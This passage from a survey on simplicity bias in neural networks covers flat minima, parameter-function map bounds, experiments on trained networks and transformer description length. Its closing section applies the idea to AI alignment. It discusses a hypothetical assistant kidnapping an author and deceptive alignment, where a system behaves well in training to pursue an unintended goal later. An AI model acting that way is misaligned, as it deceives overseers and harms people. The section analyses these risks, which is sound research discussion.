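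Of the two gaps, this work addressed size, because a few coefficients can describe a network with any number of weights. But the networks in the experiments were tiny, and nothing carried over from one task to the next. The researchers estimated that exhaustive search was practical up to about 32 bits, or some four billion strings. They planned to use evolutionary methods for longer strings, with networks for robot vision as the goal. *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015) reports that in 2013 the group's large recurrent networks (networks with feedback connections) learned to drive simulated cars from video.

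### Simplicity by gradient descent

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat minimum search favours weights that need few digits, and finds them by gradient descent instead of program search. If each weight w_ij can move by up to Δw_ij in either direction while the error stays acceptably small, the number of bits needed to state all the weights is, up to a constant, the sum of −log Δw_ij. The method adds an approximation of this sum to the training error and reduces both together. Each training step takes time proportional to the number of weights, as in ordinary training.

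In one experiment, the network had to classify points after training on 200 noisy examples. The noise means that no method can get an error rate below 9.27 percent. In ten comparisons, ordinary training ended between 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points above that limit, while flat minimum search was always within 0.25 points of it. Flat minimum search had in effect switched off all but one of the hidden units, and the task needs only one. It also beat weight decay at predicting the German stock index, although one of those tests had only 24 training examples.

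Like weight decay, this measure of flatness ignores patterns among the weights, and it would not help on the counting and position tasks. A given change to a weight changes a linear unit's output by the same amount whatever the weights are, so all solutions are equally flat and the penalty favors none of them. However, the method can train networks far too large for any program search, so it is the better candidate for large applications. It does not include incremental learning.

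By 2012, neural networks had succeeded in large applications through training rather than program search. *Self-Delimiting Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2012) lists his group's successes, including a traffic-sign competition in which its network had an error rate of 0.56 percent, about half the human rate. It also states that nobody had yet applied optimal program search to recurrent networks. Schmidhuber thought one reason was that such search was designed for programs that run one instruction at a time. He proposed networks in which a special neuron halts the computation and only the connections used before then count as the program. A search could then extend the network one connection at a time, as earlier methods had extended programs one instruction at a time, but he left the experiments to later papers.

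## The paper's place in arguments about simplicity bias, 2018–2026

By the late 2010s, researchers routinely trained networks with far more weights than training examples. Such networks can fit their examples in many different ways and even memorize images with random labels, yet they generalize well when trained on real data. One proposed explanation is simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards functions with short descriptions. Several papers that develop this explanation cite Schmidhuber's 1997 paper, for different reasons.

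Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, cite Schmidhuber's 1997 paper for the view that real-world functions are simple or structured. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, cite it for the similar expectation that real data have relatively low Kolmogorov complexity. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, describe it as a notable early search method but add that no such approach led directly to a practical training objective. Musat also cites it as part of the history of searching for simple networks.

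Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, contrast Schmidhuber's 1997 paper with their own finding that the networks they study are biased toward simplicity without the "special interventions" he proposed. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, seem to cite the paper by mistake, since they cite it only for the statement that deep networks have revolutionized machine learning. They may have meant Schmidhuber's 2015 survey of deep learning, which Valle Pérez and colleagues cite for a similar statement.

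Explaining deep learning by simplicity requires showing that simple networks generalize on regular problems, that real problems are regular, and that ordinary training finds simple networks. In the 1997 paper, Schmidhuber argues for the first claim and illustrates it on toy problems. He assumes that real problems are regular, so the paper is not evidence for that claim. It also provides no evidence that ordinary training finds simple networks, because his method imposed simplicity by making short programs the most likely candidates. On the counting task, gradient descent failed to find the simple solution.

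Goldblum and colleagues offer more direct evidence that real problems are regular. They used trained networks to compress the labels of datasets, counting the bits needed to store each network and correct its predictions. For two standard image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the total was well below the number of bits needed to store the labels directly. Random labels would almost never compress this much. However, researchers tend to publish datasets on which learning works, so the result is weaker evidence about problems in general.

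### What networks with random weights compute

Most evidence that training finds simple networks starts with networks that nobody has trained. The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function that the network computes, and many weight settings can lead to the same function. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce the function f. Valle Pérez and colleagues apply a bound that two of them had derived with Kamaludin Dingle for a much wider class of maps:

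P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The argument for the bound comes from data compression. Suppose someone lists all the functions a network can compute and gives the more likely ones shorter codewords, so that a function with probability 1/1,000 gets about ten bits. A program can then reconstruct any function from its codeword and a description of the network. If that description is short, every likely function has a short program. But a function with a short program can still be very unlikely.

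The bound applies only to simple, nonlinear maps that send many weight settings to the same function. It does not cover the linear unit in Schmidhuber's 1997 paper, because each setting of the unit's 100 weights computes a different function. The unit's failure on the counting task therefore does not contradict the later theory. The bound also does not establish whether a given network is biased. Mathematicians have proved it only for true Kolmogorov complexity and sufficiently complex functions, and the evidence for real networks is mainly experimental.

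Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random weights for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. A function of seven binary inputs can be written as a table of 128 outputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The same functions came up repeatedly, though if all were equally likely, the chance of any repeat in ten billion samples would be below one in 10^18. The r-th most common function had a probability of roughly 1/(89r), so the most common appeared about 1 percent of the time. All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how many new patterns appear as one reads through the table.

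In 2019, Mingard and colleagues proved that a bias exists in one very simple case, a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its n binary inputs is positive. If the distribution of the random weights is symmetric around zero, the number of input patterns that give a 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. This is because, for given sizes of the weights, each of the 2^n ways of choosing their signs yields a different number. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128, while the many functions that output 1 on exactly half of the 128 patterns share a total probability of 1/128.

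They also proved that adding layers strengthens this bias in infinitely wide networks. But the bias favors lopsided functions, and some balanced functions, such as copying a single input, are just as simple. Too many layers also make nearly all random networks compute a constant. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink (2026) proved something similar for a simplified layered machine. As its depth increases, its output distribution first approaches the universal prior and then collapses onto the constants true and false.

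### From random weights to trained networks

To apply these results to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent is roughly equally likely to find any of the weight settings that fit the examples. Training then works like applying Bayes' rule with P(f) as the prior.

They tested this by training the seven-input network many times on sets of 118 of the 128 input patterns, using variants of gradient descent because the plain version did not fit all the examples. How often training found each function agreed closely with the Bayesian calculation, though with some scatter. The agreement was significantly worse when the calculation assumed a smaller spread of weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to a range of networks and datasets in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training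 method and uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

The same assumption gives an upper limit on a network's expected error on new data. The limit is low if random weights are relatively likely to fit the training labels. A network trained on 10,000 images to sort handwritten digits into two groups had an error rate of 2.3 percent, against a limit of 13.4 percent. On the harder task of sorting CIFAR-10 photographs into two groups, the error rate was 32 percent and the limit 48.5 percent. Random guessing gives a 50 percent error rate, so the limit for the photographs guarantees almost nothing, although the theory correctly predicts which task is harder.

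### What happens when the bias is weaker

In these studies, networks may generalize for some other reason and merely happen to be biased towards simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of the 2023 preprint, tested this by changing the strength of the bias. They used ten-layer networks with seven binary inputs and an S-shaped activation function. In such networks, a larger spread of the initial weights, σ_w, weakens the bias. They compared σ_w = 1 with σ_w = 8.

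The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 input patterns until it got them all right, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any training set, and choosing among them at random does no better than chance on the test patterns. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than those with σ_w = 8. The most common solution at σ_w = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the solutions at σ_w = 8 were typically more complex. On very complex targets, both sets of networks did badly.

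Yet even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Random weights still mostly produce complex functions at that setting, because there are about 2^K functions of complexity K and the probability of each falls more slowly than 2^(−K). At σ_w = 1, the probability falls about as fast as 2^(−K), which offsets the growing number of functions, so random weights are about equally likely to produce functions of every complexity.

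From this, the researchers predicted the complexity K of the functions that training on m examples would find:

P(K | examples) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m

P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, and ε(K) is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity. A function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs has about one chance in 850 of passing 64 random examples. The predictions matched the trained networks well at both settings of σ_w. Changing σ_w could also affect training in other ways, but the match suggests that such effects were small.

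On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a larger σ_w likewise made random networks more complex and increased the error after training, but these networks were too large for the full calculation. The researchers also could not make the bias much stronger than normal. Their results are good evidence that simplicity bias helps small networks generalize on simple tasks, but they do not explain why one well-designed network does better than another.

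### Transformers and short programs

Goldblum and colleagues found a similar preference in language models. They measured the complexity of a number sequence by the size of the shortest formula that generates it in a small language they had designed. GPT-3 (2020) gave exponentially higher probability to simpler sequences, and this preference was stronger in its larger versions. Even models with random weights preferred simple sequences.

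Shaw and colleagues asked whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, could be trained directly for low Kolmogorov complexity. Their training objective, which follows Rissanen's principle, is the total description length of the network and the correct answers. They proved that some objectives of this kind are asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the transformer's time and memory grow, the lowest achievable description length becomes as short as any rival scheme's, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. In the proof, they turn a transformer into an interpreter and store a program in part of its weights.

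One such objective, which works with gradient descent, gives shorter descriptions to weights that cluster around a few shared values, as the mixtures of bell curves from the early 1990s did. The researchers tested it on parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They also built a simple solution by hand to find out whether any failure came from the objective or from the search for its minimum. In the table, "longer strings" are longer than those in training.

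| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective correctly favoured the simple network for parity, but training from random weights ended with a description more than 3,000 times longer than the simple network's. Both networks trained from random weights fitted the training data but did little better than guessing on longer strings. This is evidence against the general claim that ordinary training finds the network with the shortest program.

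Musat's theorem concerns ordinary weight decay instead of a new objective. The version of November 2026 makes the link between small weights and short programs exact in the limit. For the sum of squared weights, it states that

min Σw² / δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The minimum is over all networks that compute f, and δ is the fixed step between allowed weight values. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Each nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the sum, so the left side essentially counts nonzero weights. In a large network, the position of a nonzero weight can store about log₂ K(f) bits. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights.

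The theorem applies to looped transformers whose memory can grow without limit. It describes the best possible weights, not the weights that training reaches, and the parity experiment shows that these can differ greatly. Musat also found that the result does not easily extend to random weights. If one draws the weights of ever larger looped networks independently, either networks with small weight norms become vanishingly rare or almost all networks never produce output. So the theorem supports weight decay as a measure of simplicity, but it doesn't show that looped networks have the kind of prior that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured.

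### Short programs that feedforward networks miss

A short loop can copy a string of bits or check whether it is a palindrome. A fully connected feedforward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers and has no loop, so it needs separate weights for each position. What it learns about one position does not carry over to the others.

A neural network trained to copy binary numbers, but only on odd ones, can fit every example by always outputting 1 as the last bit, because odd numbers always end in 1. It will then get even numbers wrong. A program that copies every bit would be shorter, but nothing in the training examples or the weights connects the last bit to the rest. The linear unit in Schmidhuber's 1997 paper had the same difficulty with inputs that were never on during training.

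Defenders of simplicity bias largely accept this objection. In the discussion *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a commenter who appears to be Mingard agrees that "Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure of complexity here". The objection is also compatible with the bound, under which likely functions are simple but simple functions can still be unlikely. Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained similar results with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for a function and the function's sensitivity to input changes.

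Critics in forum discussions reply that all these tests treat the input as a few separate bits. For images and sounds, it matters whether similar inputs get similar outputs, and a preference for such smooth functions might explain generalization without reference to programs. Smooth functions have short descriptions, but so do many functions that are not smooth. Defenders answer that the measures on bits are only a proxy, and that a pattern found with several of them probably holds for better measures too. That seems reasonable for the broad claim that networks avoid very irregular functions. It is less convincing as a way to predict which of two fairly simple functions a network will learn, because that depends on the architecture.

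Some writers propose a closer connection with program search. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* suggests that deep learning succeeds because it is a practical way to search for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius sketches how training might roughly approximate Solomonoff's method, but concedes that the derivation involves "a lot of hand waving". The parity result counts against strong versions of this idea.

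### Predicting the goals of AI systems

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Several goals may fit the same training examples but lead to different behaviour in new situations, and some writers use simplicity bias to predict which one a system will acquire. The forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* imagines someone asking a future version of Apple's assistant Siri for a story. Siri could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one, and both might be consistent with its training. The post predicts that Siri will copy a story, because the instructions for doing so are shorter. It relies on the work of Valle Pérez, Dingle and their colleagues, and its references do not include the 1997 paper.

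The writer admits that the prediction tends to break down when examined closely, partly because description length depends on the language. If every additional bit halves a function's probability, a goal that takes ten more bits to describe is about 1,000 times less likely. But changing the language can easily add or remove ten bits, which may reverse the prediction. A commenter also objects that building a new agent for a task can be simple even when explaining what the agent would do is complicated. The writer answers that a short description of such an agent is itself a short program for the task. That is correct, but it weakens the reassuring conclusion, because a short program can then lead to elaborate and harmful actions.

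The same reasoning can support a pessimistic prediction. If the intended goal is complicated, an unintended one may be shorter to describe, and a system with that simpler goal might behave well during training because it expects to benefit later. Evan Hubinger and Joe Carlsmith have both written about this possibility, known as deceptive alignment or scheming. But a deceptive system has to work out how to appear well behaved, which takes extra computation. That would raise its Levin complexity, which also takes running time into account.

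Commenters on the Siri post also disagree about how useful the theory is. One calls the upper bound "not very interesting", while another regards understanding the biases of training as one of the main bottlenecks in making systems acquire the intended goals. The post's writer defends the bound by saying that actual probabilities often seem to lie close to it. But the evidence relates only indirectly to the prediction. The most detailed experiments compared complete tables of 128 answers, and none measured how many bits it takes to describe a goal. Two goals that both fit the training data may also differ so little in complexity that the architecture or the details of training determine which one the system learns.
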